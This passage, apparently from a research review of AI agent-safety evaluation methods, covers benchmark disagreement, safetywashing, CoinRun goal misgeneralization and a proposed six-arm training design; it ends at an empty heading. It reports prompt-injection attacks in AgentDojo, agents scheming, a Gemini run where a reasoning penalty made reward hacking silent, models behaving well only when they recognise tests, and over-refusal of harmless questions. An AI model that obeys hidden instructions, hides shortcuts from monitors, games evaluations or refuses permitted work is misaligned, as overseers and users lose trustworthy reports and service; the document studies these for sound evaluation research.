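Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of 18 models on AgentHarm, last on R-Judge specificity and second to last on InjecAgent. GPT-4.1-nano ranked first on InjecAgent and thirteenth on AgentHarm. Wang and colleagues point out that recognising danger in a record, ignoring hidden instructions and declining a malicious request are different things, so this disagreement doesn't prove that any benchmark is faulty. But a developer who picks a model by its score on one benchmark may get a poor result on another.

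Across 18 models, the audit found a rank correlation of +0.02 between R-Judge specificity and performance on AgentHarm. (A rank correlation is +1 if two scores put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.) An early version of the audit seemed to show a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64 among the first seven models. That result could easily be due to chance, because a quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The figure for 18 models is also unstable, and leaving out one developer's models at a time moved it between −0.22 and +0.39.

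Li and colleagues found a similar lack of agreement when they ran 12 newer models on four benchmarks. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's W, is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, and it came out at 0.10. This result has two weaknesses:

- On InjecAgent, 10 of the 11 models in the calculation had an attack success rate of zero, so that benchmark could hardly rank them.
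- GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell for every attack on another prompt-injection benchmark, AgentDojo, but for none on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues regard this as a real vulnerability of models that follow instructions well. A scoring error that swapped success and failure could also produce such extreme figures, and it would turn the strongest disagreement in the study into agreement.

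In their audit, Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark, tested only five models on AgentDojo, and planned later stages after seeing earlier results. Their measure of capability combines two knowledge tests that don't involve using tools, so it can't rule out that skill with tools explains part of a safety score.

### Safetywashing: checking safety scores against capability

The practice of comparing safety scores with capability goes back to Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. The title is their term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Their test has three steps:

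1. Collect the scores of many models (26 chat models in the main analysis) on 12 capability benchmarks and put the scores on a common scale.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores that varies most between models. This combination captured 71% of the variation and serves as each model's capability score.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score, with all safety scores arranged so that higher means safer.

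| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that seek harmful answers | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in story games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

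About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability, so a developer could improve those scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

On MACHIAVELLI, more capable models tended to score as less safe on all three harm measures (correlations of −0.46 to −0.53), though the scores differed little between models. More recent results for three models don't fit this pattern, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned the most points and committed the fewest violations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that a model's choices in described scenes predict what it would do as an agent with real tools, but they call this an open empirical question.

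Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned about positive correlations, but a strong negative one can mean that a model looks safe because it is weak. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of GPT-2, an early language model that can't produce some of the harmful outputs that GPT-5 can. A weak model deserves its good score on WMDP, where ignorance is the aim, but not on a benchmark meant to measure values.

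A safety score can also mix refusal with skill when its correlation with capability is near zero. Suppose one agent refuses half of all harmful requests and completes 80% of the work on the rest, while a weaker agent refuses nothing and completes 40%. Both have a harm score of 40%. If models generally followed this pattern, capability would not correlate with the safety score even though it strongly affected both refusal and skill.

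The correlation between capability and safety scores can also depend on the choice of score and models. In the 2026 audit, R-Judge's F1 correlated with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at +0.76, but its specificity correlated at only +0.16. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) found a positive relationship between capability and scores on a newer benchmark. It tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering honesty, resistance to manipulation, acceptance of human oversight and other behaviours. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others, and a single factor captured 60% of the variation in scores. Among the 19 models with a published capability index, this factor's correlation with capability was 0.72 (about 52% shared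 variation).

This doesn't show that capability produced the good behaviour. Developers with the resources to build the strongest models may also spend more on safety training. Some behaviours on the list, such as noticing a user's attempt to manipulate the model, take skill, so a weak model might fail at them whatever its values.

### Fewer tools

Developers can also make an agent safer by taking tools away. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. Removing a tool works like an action mask, because the agent can no longer choose to call that tool.

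*AgentDojo* (2024) provides a setting for studying this, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. The agent works with emails, bank accounts, travel bookings and team messages while an attacker's instructions are hidden in the data it reads. In one example from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the user wants a summary of unread emails forwarded to a team leader, and the attacker wants calendar events sent to an outside server. Without access to the calendar, the agent can do the user's task but can't fetch the events. If the attacker wanted the emails instead, the attack would need the same tools as the user's task, so removing calendar access wouldn't help.

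A restricted agent that resists the first attack but fails against the second has not learned to reject hidden instructions. Its score would rise with the share of attacks that need a tool the agent lacks, much as the moral ban in the 100-action puzzle performed better when few solutions were harmful.

The choice of tools can greatly change measured behaviour. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hopman and colleagues that measured how often agents scheme, meaning that they secretly work against the people overseeing them. Removing one tool cut the rate from 59% to 3%. If the agent needed that tool to carry out its scheme, the drop reflects a lost opportunity and is weak evidence about its values. The tool's presence might also have prompted the scheme, in which case removing it did change what the agent tried to do.

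A shorter tool list could raise ordinary task success in two ways. The agent has fewer wrong tools to choose from, and it is less likely to abandon the user's task to follow an attacker. The second effect could be large, since GPT-4o completed 69% of AgentDojo's tasks normally but only 50% under attack, according to Li and colleagues. Researchers can separate the two effects by also running the restricted agent without attacks. Any gain that remains must come from having fewer wrong tools.

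A size-matched control would remove as many tools as the security restriction does, but only tools that neither the user nor the attacker needs. If this raised task success as much as the security restriction did, the gain would come from pruning. Attack success should fall much less than under the security restriction, since the attacker's tools would still be available.

The text-game results suggest that the gain from pruning may be small for a strong language model. Modest changes to the length of CALM's shortlist barely affected its score, whereas a mask made a large difference in μRTS, where almost every option was useless. A capable language model is probably closer to the text-game case, since it can use tool descriptions to rule out a hotel-booking tool when the task is to read an email. An agent with hundreds of similar tools might gain more from pruning.

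Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, 26 give agents a constrained set of tools, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent is safe or just lacks the means to do harm. One solution is to keep a dangerous tool on the list but disconnect it from real systems. AgentHarm's tools already work this way, returning made-up results and having no outside effects, so researchers can see whether an agent tries to use a tool without letting it do damage.

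### Paired tasks and three outcomes

An agent can also get a perfect AgentHarm safety score of 1 by refusing every request. Near-blanket refusal may have helped Claude 3 Haiku, which came second in the audit with 0.81. On a separate test, it refused 60% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, while most other models refused 15% or fewer. Across 17 models, however, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and this kind of over-refusal was −0.01, so blanket refusal doesn't seem to explain the overall ranking.

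Pairing each harmful task with a harmless one that needs similar skills exposes agents that refuse everything and agents that can't use the tools, because both fail the harmless tasks. Only an agent that does well on the harmless task and declines the harmful one gives good evidence of restraint.

AgentDojo has a similar check for prompt injection. It gives the agent each of the attacker's tasks as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't complete a task even then, its failure to complete that task under attack isn't evidence that it resisted.

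The harmful and harmless tasks in each pair are never perfectly matched. In the 2024 AgentHarm results, Claude 3 Sonnet scored higher on the harmful tasks it accepted than on the harmless set. It accepted only about a quarter of the harmful tasks, and those may have been the easier ones. Comparing each accepted task with its own harmless version would reduce this problem.

Researchers should report how often the agent refused, how often it tried and failed, and how often it succeeded. A single pass rate usually merges refusals with failed attempts. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, 24 report only safety, 12 report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them in one score, and one measures over-refusal.

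Some cases remain unclear even with these three outcomes. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o sometimes accepted a harmful task and then did something else, such as writing a post that discouraged self-harm when the user had asked for one that encouraged it. This counts as a failure under the grading criteria, though the model was plainly able to write the post. Success on the harmless version of the task would indicate that the failure was probably due to reluctance, which a reader could confirm from the transcript.

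## CoinRun: finding out which goal an agent learned

An agent that can do harm but doesn't may have learned to avoid harm, or it may have learned another goal that produces the same behavior. Researchers can tell two such goals apart by testing the agent in a situation where they lead to different actions. For example, in the simple video game CoinRun, the two goals were collecting a coin and running to the right.

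### Moving the coin

CoinRun first appeared in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, and a coin lies at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels, and the agents learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

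Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels, and their agent missed the coin in 41% of them. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind the agent. It collected the coin in the other 59% of levels largely because many coins lay on the way to the end. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random, without reacting to the game, missed 44.5%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the trained agent's small lead to its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the random program as a control, the 59% success rate could have been mistaken for partial learning of the intended goal.

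### A few levels that separate the goals

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin's position randomized in a small share of the levels. Randomizing it in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20% of each level went on to collect coins anywhere.

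Other games needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they varied the cheese's position during training, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

Armstrong and colleagues used human feedback instead. Their company's method, ACE, compared scenes from the new levels with rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training. It produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and a person could choose between them by looking at an image of each. That single choice supplied information that the 100,000 training levels lacked. After more training towards the chosen goal, the agent missed 28% of the coins and turned back for one that the ordinary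 agent had left behind. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because only the ACE agent trained on levels with moved coins. The method is also proprietary, so the result is harder for others to check.

### Why training scores could not reveal the goal

In the original levels, an agent gets the coin exactly when it reaches the end. A reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end are therefore equal on every run, and any policy earns the same score under both. Bayes' rule shows what this means for somebody trying to infer the agent's goal from its scores:

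odds after seeing the scores = odds before × P(scores | coin goal) / P(scores | end goal)

If agents with either goal play these levels equally well, the fraction equals 1 and the scores don't change the odds, no matter how many levels of the same kind are added. The goal an agent learns then depends on its inductive bias, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that moving right was easier to learn than moving to the coin.

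Moving the coin changes the fraction. Suppose an agent seeking the coin would miss it in 10% of the new levels and an agent running to the end would miss it in 45%. Each miss multiplies the odds that the agent's goal is to run to the end, rather than to reach the coin, by 4.5, and three misses multiply them by about 91.

### When harm never pays

The same ambiguity arises when harmful actions are also useless in training. An agent that cares only about points and one that also avoids harm would then behave alike:

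| Kind of action | Agent that seeks points and avoids harm | Agent that only seeks points |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and useful | Takes it | Takes it |
| Harmless and useless | Skips it | Skips it |
| Harmful and useless | Skips it | Skips it |
| Harmful and useful | Skips it, unless the reward is too tempting | Takes it |

Only the last row distinguishes the two agents, so the working definition of value learning requires an agent to avoid harm when harm would be useful. A removal test doesn't provide this evidence if harm is still useless after the constraint is removed.

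Constraints can themselves make it unclear which goal an agent learned. An agent never finds out whether a masked action would have earned reward, and it may avoid a penalised action only to protect its score. Some harmful actions earn reward in Jiminy Cricket, but the trained agents made so little progress that they may seldom have discovered this.

The CoinRun results suggest remedying this by including some training situations where harm helps with the task but the training signal still discourages it. It is unknown whether 2% would be enough, because harm, unlike the coin, takes many forms.

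An agent could also learn to avoid the wrong feature of harmful actions. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour rather than the shape. Similarly, an agent trained to avoid harmful commands may have learned to avoid violent verbs. Researchers could test this with a harmless command such as "beat the eggs" and a harmful one such as "close the valve" when the valve controls a diver's air supply.

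Misgeneralization might sometimes produce good behaviour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game that rewarded opening chests and where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it couldn't use the extra ones. An agent that learned to help other characters because they gave it useful items might likewise keep helping them when they had nothing to give.

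### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Google found a similar ambiguity in training a language model. Such models sometimes reward hack, meaning they take shortcuts that satisfy the program grading them without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before its answer. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

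The model could reduce the penalty on its reasoning by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. A researcher who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement either way.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail about the run, which was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. If those signs accurately reflect how often the model took shortcuts, silent shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2), while the ones the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. Most of the 61% drop would then reflect a change in what the model wrote rather than in what it did.

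Google also compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which supports the view that the penalty caused the silence. But the penalty may not have caused the 26% rise in shortcuts, since the model could have found more of them just by training for longer. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

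### Measuring values through conflicts

Some researchers now try to measure an agent's values by giving it tasks in which those values conflict. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such effort, with 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated software environments. Each task sets two values against each other, such as loyalty and fairness, without telling the agent about the conflict.

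Psychologists checked every task and two model solutions, one for each value. A language model then scores the agent's actions from 0 to 2 on a list of criteria for each value. The value with the higher total wins that task, and a formula turns the wins into a ranking:

P(value v wins against value u) = θ_v / (θ_v + θ_u)

Here θ is the estimated strength of a value. If loyalty has a strength of 3 and fairness a strength of 1, the agent should favour loyalty in 75% of conflicts between the two.

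Dong and colleagues gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and the models' value profiles differed greatly between the two formats. A model's answers to a questionnaire are therefore a poor guide to its priorities as an agent. Part of the difference may come from the method, since a multiple-choice question shows the model its options, while an agent task requires a judge to interpret the model's actions.

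A model's scores for values also depend on its harness, the software that supplies its tools and instructions and carries out its actions. The researchers ran three models in four harnesses and compared each model's highest and lowest score for each value. The gap exceeded 1 point in 74% of cases and 2 points in 26%, on what appears to be a 10-point scale. The same harness could also affect models differently. Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67.

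A low score could mean that an agent lacked the skill to act on a value. The researchers partly tested for this by also instructing agents to follow a particular order of values. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for purity, a concern with things like decency and self-restraint, then rose from 3.50 to 9.17 in one harness, so the model evidently already had the skill. But if instructions can reorder an agent's values so easily, the original ranking may be of little use for predicting how it will behave for a different user.

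The 14 models had similar rankings. In one set of 14 everyday values, privacy came last or second to last for 13 of the models. (The paper's text gives this result for all 14, but in its table privacy is twelfth for Claude Sonnet 4.6.) The models may share these priorities, or protecting privacy may have been harder or less natural in these tasks. Differences between models on the same tasks are better evidence about the models than similar rankings are.

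Agent-ValueBench also tests values against each other but not against reward, which is the comparison that matters most for value learning. An agent could consistently rank care above loyalty and still give up both for points.

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing values against reward. In one scenario, an AI system summarises patient records for an overcrowded hospital. Nobody asks it to do anything wrong, but it could work faster by sending the records to an outside service. Misbehaviour in such scenarios was common across the 21 agents tested. Its frequency depended strongly on the role the prompt gave the agent and on whether the prompt presented the situation as real.

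### Do the tests find stable values?

If small changes in wording reverse an agent's choices, a single test says little about its values. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, studied this with nine models and three dilemmas. In one dilemma, an agent detects a chemical leak but has orders to wait for a legal review. They propose four conditions that consistent behaviour should meet, whatever values lie behind it:

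- Rewording the situation should not change the choice.
- As the stakes rise, the choice may switch once but should not go back and forth.
- Repeated runs of the same situation should mostly give the same choice.
- The agent should not pick an option when everyone affected prefers another and the rules allow it.

The researchers wrote five versions of each dilemma at five levels of severity and ran each combination 100 times. No model behaved consistently across all three dilemmas. Rewording alone changed how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. Chance can't explain this, since a true rate of 50% would typically vary by only about 5 points over 100 runs.

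Libert and colleagues conclude that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to these agents. That conclusion is too strong for evidence from three dilemmas, each designed to have two defensible answers. A model with no strong preference between the answers might follow small cues in the wording but still consistently refuse to poison somebody for money. The results show that researchers should reword a test several times before attributing its outcome to values.

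### Can a finite set of tests identify values?

No matter how many tests an agent passes, its behaviour in them could be explained by different sets of values, some of which would make it behave differently elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues relate goal misgeneralization to this ambiguity, a known problem in inferring goals from behaviour. Some of the ambiguity is harmless; doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. It matters when the possible goals would lead to different behaviour in situations that haven't been tested.

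The objection is correct, but researchers usually need only to rule out a few plausible alternatives, seldom to identify a single set of values, and a finite test can rule those alternatives out. In CoinRun, the agent might have been running to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been, rather than simply to the right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it was not aiming for the wall, and the true rate of exceptions is probably below about 3%. The agent might still have been running away from its starting point, which a mirror-image level could test.

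Evidence from inside an agent can also help, but it needs careful interpretation. The CoinRun agent had a critic, a second part that estimated future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were about the same with and without a visible coin, which supports the conclusion that the agent had not learned to value coins. Yet the estimates were highest just before the wall, even though the part that chose the moves sent the agent straight through it, so someone who looked only at the critic would have named the wrong goal.

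A language model may behave well only when it recognises a test, and this alternative is harder to rule out. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Adding more tests that the model can recognise wouldn't help, because such a model would pass them all. Researchers would need tests that the model can't tell from ordinary use, or records of what it does in ordinary use. The model's written reasoning may show whether it suspects a test, but this evidence is weaker if training has penalised the content of that reasoning.

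## One experimental design that separates the two effects

Researchers have tried nearly every test needed to separate the effect of an easier search from the effect of the agent's values, but none of the studies compared here ran them all on the same agent. The biggest gap is that none combined a size-matched control with a test that removes the constraint, in games that reward harmful actions. A design with six training arms would fill this gap. It would split the overall gain into the part that comes from a shorter search and the part that comes from the constraint's content, then measure how much restraint the agent keeps without the constraint.

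### The cases side by side

In the last two columns, arrows run from the comparison agent to the agent with the constraint or aid.

| Case | Choices at each step | Did harm pay? | Main controls | Task score | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiminy Cricket, CMPS filter | About 30 shortlisted commands | Sometimes | Second filter of similar size; oracle | 3.68% → 3.64% | 3.13 → 1.90 |
| GALAD, against CMPS+ | 40 sampled commands | Sometimes | Reversed values; oracle | 3.62% → 3.76% | 2.16 → 1.26 |
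| MACHIAVELLI, test-time shaping at a weight of 0.2 | A short menu | Often | Steering towards harm | 29.7 → 19.2 | 162 → 106 |
| TextQuests, hint booklets | Any typed command | Sometimes | Same model with and without hints | 18.9% → 36.6% | 16.0 → 16.9 |
| μRTS, mask on the largest map | 576 squares, usually 2 valid | No harm involved | Penalty in place of the mask; removal test | 0.5 → 40 | Not measured |
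| *Snake*, shield throughout | A few corridors | No, crashes lost points | Every combination of training and use | 870 → 906 wins | No losses by collision with the shield on |
| Qwen, rewards for correct answers | Any answer it can write | No harm involved | Random and wrong-answer rewards | 49.4% → 78.5% (70.8% with random rewards) | Not measured |
| AgentHarm, models compared | A set of tools | Harm was the task | Harmless version of each task | No constraint tested | No constraint tested |
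| CoinRun, moved coin | A few movements | No harm involved | Program that moves at random | Missed 41% of coins | Not measured |

The second filter in Jiminy Cricket comes closest to a size-matched control, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't report testing the agents without their filters. The *Snake* study did test agents without their shield, but it had no control for the number of moves the shield blocked.

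None of these studies varied how many points harmful actions earned while keeping the rest of the game the same. Each benchmark has its own fixed mix of harmful actions and rewards. Mujtaba and colleagues, for example, chose their ten MACHIAVELLI games for frequent and varied violations and left out any game that lacked one of the ten most common kinds. Their constraints therefore had many harmful actions to prevent, and preventing them may have lost the agent many points.

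### Why a random ban can mislead

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared targeted pruning with random pruning in *Knowing What Not to Do*, a study with no moral element. GPT-4 wrote rules that stopped software agents from trying pointless actions while they learned to manage a company's stock or a city's traffic lights. The rules applied only during training. In simulations with 100 products, the full method raised average profit by 39.1% over the same learning algorithm without pruning. When the agents instead ignored a random portion of their actions, profit rose by only 2.1%. With 500 products, profit rose by 29.7% with the full method and fell by 0.5% with random pruning.

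This control shows little about how much a shorter list helps, because the agents seem to have drawn a new random set at every decision. In the 100-action puzzle, banning 40 random actions before each guess leaves the solution available 60% of the time, and the agent then picks it with probability 1/60. Its chance on each guess is 0.6 × 1/60, or 1 in 100, the same as with no ban. A random ban reliably shortens the search only if it stays the same from one guess to the next and leaves the solution available.

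A control should also share everything with the method under study except the choice of banned actions. In the traffic experiments, the full method cut average delays by 9.7% and random pruning cut them by 0.1%, but only the full method trained 16 policies at a time and repeatedly continued from the best one. When Liu and colleagues kept that procedure and dropped GPT-4's rules, delays still fell by 9.1%. In the stock simulations with 100 products, the same change turned a 39.1% gain into a 2.8% loss, so the rules did matter there.

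### Building a size-matched ban

For a moral filter in a text game, researchers could build the control like this:

1. Give every possible command a random number and keep it for the whole training run.
2. At each step, run the moral filter on the control agent's own list and count the commands it would block.
3. Block that many commands, starting with the lowest random numbers, whether or not they are harmful.
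4. Never block a command where it is the next step of one known solution, such as the expert walkthrough that comes with each Jiminy Cricket game.
5. Draw new numbers for the next training run, so that one lucky set can't decide the result.

If either ban would cover the whole list, it lapses for that step, as in Liu and colleagues' method.

The fourth rule keeps the task solvable, but it uses information about the solution. A moral filter is built without that information, so it may delete a step the player needs. Researchers should therefore also run a version of the control in which any action can be banned. In the 100-action puzzle, a random ban helped when it spared the solution and hurt when it didn't.

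### Six training arms

| Arm | What it blocks during training | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Nothing | Baseline |
| Value-based | Actions that the moral filter flags | The constraint under study |
| Size-matched random | As many actions, by the procedure above | Gain from a shorter list alone |
| Size-matched task relevance | As many actions, chosen because they don't help with the task | Gain from pruning well |
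| Reversed values | As many actions, chosen from those the filter rates least harmful, sparing one solution | Check that harm depends on the filter's judgement |
| Oracle | Actions the benchmark labels harmful, plus random others to reach the same size | Effect of perfect moral labels |

The task-relevance arm tests whether the moral filter beats the random ban at the task simply because it prunes better. This can happen where harmful actions are useless for the task, because a good moral filter then removes only useless actions, while a random ban sometimes removes a helpful action that isn't part of the known solution. If the task-relevance arm does at least as well as the moral filter, better pruning is enough to explain the moral filter's advantage over the random ban.

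Researchers have built such masks for other purposes. In *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), masks kept on average 70% of the action space in one task and 25% in another, and agents generally learned faster with them. But judgements about relevance can be wrong. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) found that masks sometimes lowered success on one task by ruling out a better solution, although they raised it from at most 70% to at least 80% on the most complex task. One of Liu and colleagues' hand-written rules cut profit by 32.7% with 500 products.

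The oracle needs the extra random actions because perfect labels can flag far fewer actions than an imperfect filter, as they did in Jiminy Cricket. Without these extra actions, the oracle would differ from the filter in both accuracy and the number of actions flagged.

After training, researchers freeze each agent's policy and have it play once with its constraint and once without. The agent that trained without a constraint also plays with the moral filter on, to measure the filter's effect on an agent that did not train with it.

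### Three versions of each game

The games should come in versions that differ only in what harm achieves. Suppose the player has to get past a guarded gate:

- **Useless harm:** attacking the guard achieves nothing, but a key lies in a distant room.
- **Useful harm:** attacking the guard opens the gate at once, and the key also works.
- **Necessary harm:** there is no key, and only an attack opens the gate.

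Patterson, Neumann and colleagues recommend starting with small diagnostic environments where researchers are confident of the outcome (*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). In this experiment, an oracle that blocks every attack should never get through the gate in the third version. If it does, the game or its labels contain a mistake. They also warn that people who design a new environment can easily end up favouring their own method, which is a good reason to finalise all three versions before training the first agent.

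The version in which harm is useful matters most for testing value learning. If training resumes in that version without the filter, an agent that merely lacked experience should start attacking the guard once it discovers the shortcut. An agent with some aversion to harm should attack later, less often or only for a larger reward.

### The estimates

Let T be the average completion and H the average harm score. The first word in the brackets names the training arm, and the second gives the position of the constraint during the test.

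Search effect = T(random, on) − T(none, off)

Content effect = T(value, on) − T(random, on)

The two effects add up to the headline gain, T(value, on) − T(none, off). Replacing T with H gives the same breakdown for harm, where a negative number means a reduction.

The third estimate compares the two kinds of training when both agents run free:

Retained effect = H(none, off) − H(value, off)

A positive retained effect means that the agent trained under the moral constraint does less harm even after the constraint is removed. The retained effect of the *Snake* shield was negative, since agents trained with the shield crashed more often once it was removed.

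Even a positive retained effect can come from search, if the ban merely helped the agent learn a good route. The size-matched arm can correct for this:

Retained content effect = H(random, off) − H(value, off)

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a team runs all six arms in the version of a game where harm is useful. All of these numbers are invented.

| Training arm | Completion, constraint on | Harm, constraint on | Completion, constraint off | Harm, constraint off |
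|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint (moral filter added for the "on" test) | 31% | 12 | 30% | 20 |
| Value-based | 40% | 8 | 37% | 15 |
| Size-matched random | 39% | 15 | 37% | 16 |
| Size-matched task relevance | 44% | 14 | 42% | 15 |
| Reversed values | 36% | 19 | 35% | 18 |
| Oracle | 40% | 1 | 37% | 15 |

A paper that compared only the value-based agent and the unconstrained one would report that the moral agent completed a third more of the game and did 60% less harm. The breakdown is less flattering:

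| | Completion | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Headline change | +10 points | −12 |
| Search effect | +9 points | −5 |
| Content effect | +1 point | −7 |

Pruning the search space accounts for 90% of the gain in completion and 42% of the reduction in harm. While the filter is on, its moral content prevents 7 points of harm that a random ban of the same size would not. Perfect moral labels bring no further progress, and pruning for relevance helps the agent more than moral filtering with either set of labels.

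The retained effect is 5 points (20 − 15). The agent trained under the random ban improved by 4 points, so the moral content explains only 1 of the 5.

Relative harm would obscure most of this because it falls by 70% with the moral filter, from 0.67 to 0.20, but also by 42% with the random ban.

### The size of a soft constraint

A ban has an obvious size, the number of actions it removes, but a penalty that makes actions less likely has no equally obvious measure. *No Prior Mask* (2023), for example, tested a soft mask that lowers an action's probability when the action resembles many others.

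One way to define a size starts from the formula for a mask. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) gives each action a weight m, which is 1 for an available action and practically 0 for a blocked one, and adds log m to the action's logit. The same formula works for weights in between:

π_m(a) = π(a) m(a) / Σ_b π(b) m(b)

Here π is the agent's policy before the constraint and π_m the policy after it. For an agent that picks actions in proportion to exp(Q), subtracting a penalty γ from an action's Q-value is the same as giving it a weight of exp(−γ). The probability mass removed is then

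R = 1 − Σ_a π(a) m(a)

With a hard ban, R is the chance that the agent would otherwise have picked a blocked action.

Another measure is entropy, H_π = −Σ π(a) log π(a). The effective number of actions the agent is choosing among is exp(H_π), which equals 10 when there are ten equally likely actions.

The two measures can give different results. Halving the weights of four of those ten actions and banning two of the ten both remove 20% of the probability mass, but halving leaves an effective number of about 9.5 and banning leaves 8. A ban can even raise entropy. If an agent gives a harmful action a 97% probability and three others 1% each, banning the harmful action raises the effective number from about 1.2 to 3.

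Entropy is a better measure of search breadth early in training, when the agent still spreads its choices widely. Mass removed is a safer measure later, when a constraint may be blocking choices the agent has come to prefer. A sensible default is to match the control on mass removed at each step and report the entropy as well. If a second control, matched on entropy, gives a clearly different estimate of the search effect, the paper should report both.

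### When the two effects interact

The formulas above account for shortening the list first and adding the moral content second. Reversing the order can give a different answer, as the 100-action puzzle shows. In that puzzle, the moral ban prevents 40 harmful acts. A random ban that spares the solution prevents 16, so the remaining 24 are attributed to the moral content.

If we first replace the 40 harmful actions with 40 harmless, useless ones, the list stays at 100 and the agent still needs 100 tries, but it does no harm. Changing the content then prevents all 40 harmful acts, and shortening the list afterwards prevents none. The number of harmful acts prevented by changing the content is therefore 40 if that change comes first and 24 if the list is shortened first.

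The 40 tries saved don't have this problem. They come entirely from the shorter list in either order.

A seventh arm that replaces harmful actions instead of deleting them would measure the difference. GALAD's generator already does something similar, because it fills its list of 40 commands regardless of which ones it leaves out. Researchers who can't run this arm should describe their content effect as the effect of moral content in an already shortened search.

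Training and use can also interact. In the invented example, switching on the moral filter prevents 8 points of harm for the agent trained without it and 7 for the agent trained with it. In *Snake*, the shield helped the agent trained with it about three times as much as the agent trained without it.

### Language models that recognise the test

A language model may detect that it is in an experiment, especially if the arms look different. The prompt should therefore be identical in every arm and should not mention the constraint. Blocked commands can also reveal the experiment, so in a text game the filter could return the game's usual reply to an unrecognized command, which the model will sometimes receive anyway.

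Removing the filter also removes those extra replies. Researchers could keep their number similar by adding a test that replaces the moral filter with the random ban. A model that has only learned to expect blocked commands would then see little difference, although its harmful commands would usually work.

These steps make the arms more alike, but they don't make the test look like real use. A model might learn from the constraint to avoid harm only when it suspects it is being evaluated, which would make the measured retained effect too high. Researchers can check for this by comparing how often in each arm the model mentions being tested in its written reasoning.

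Language models have usually had safety training before an experiment begins, and that training still influences them in the "no constraint" condition. The retained effect therefore measures only what the new constraint added.

### How many runs

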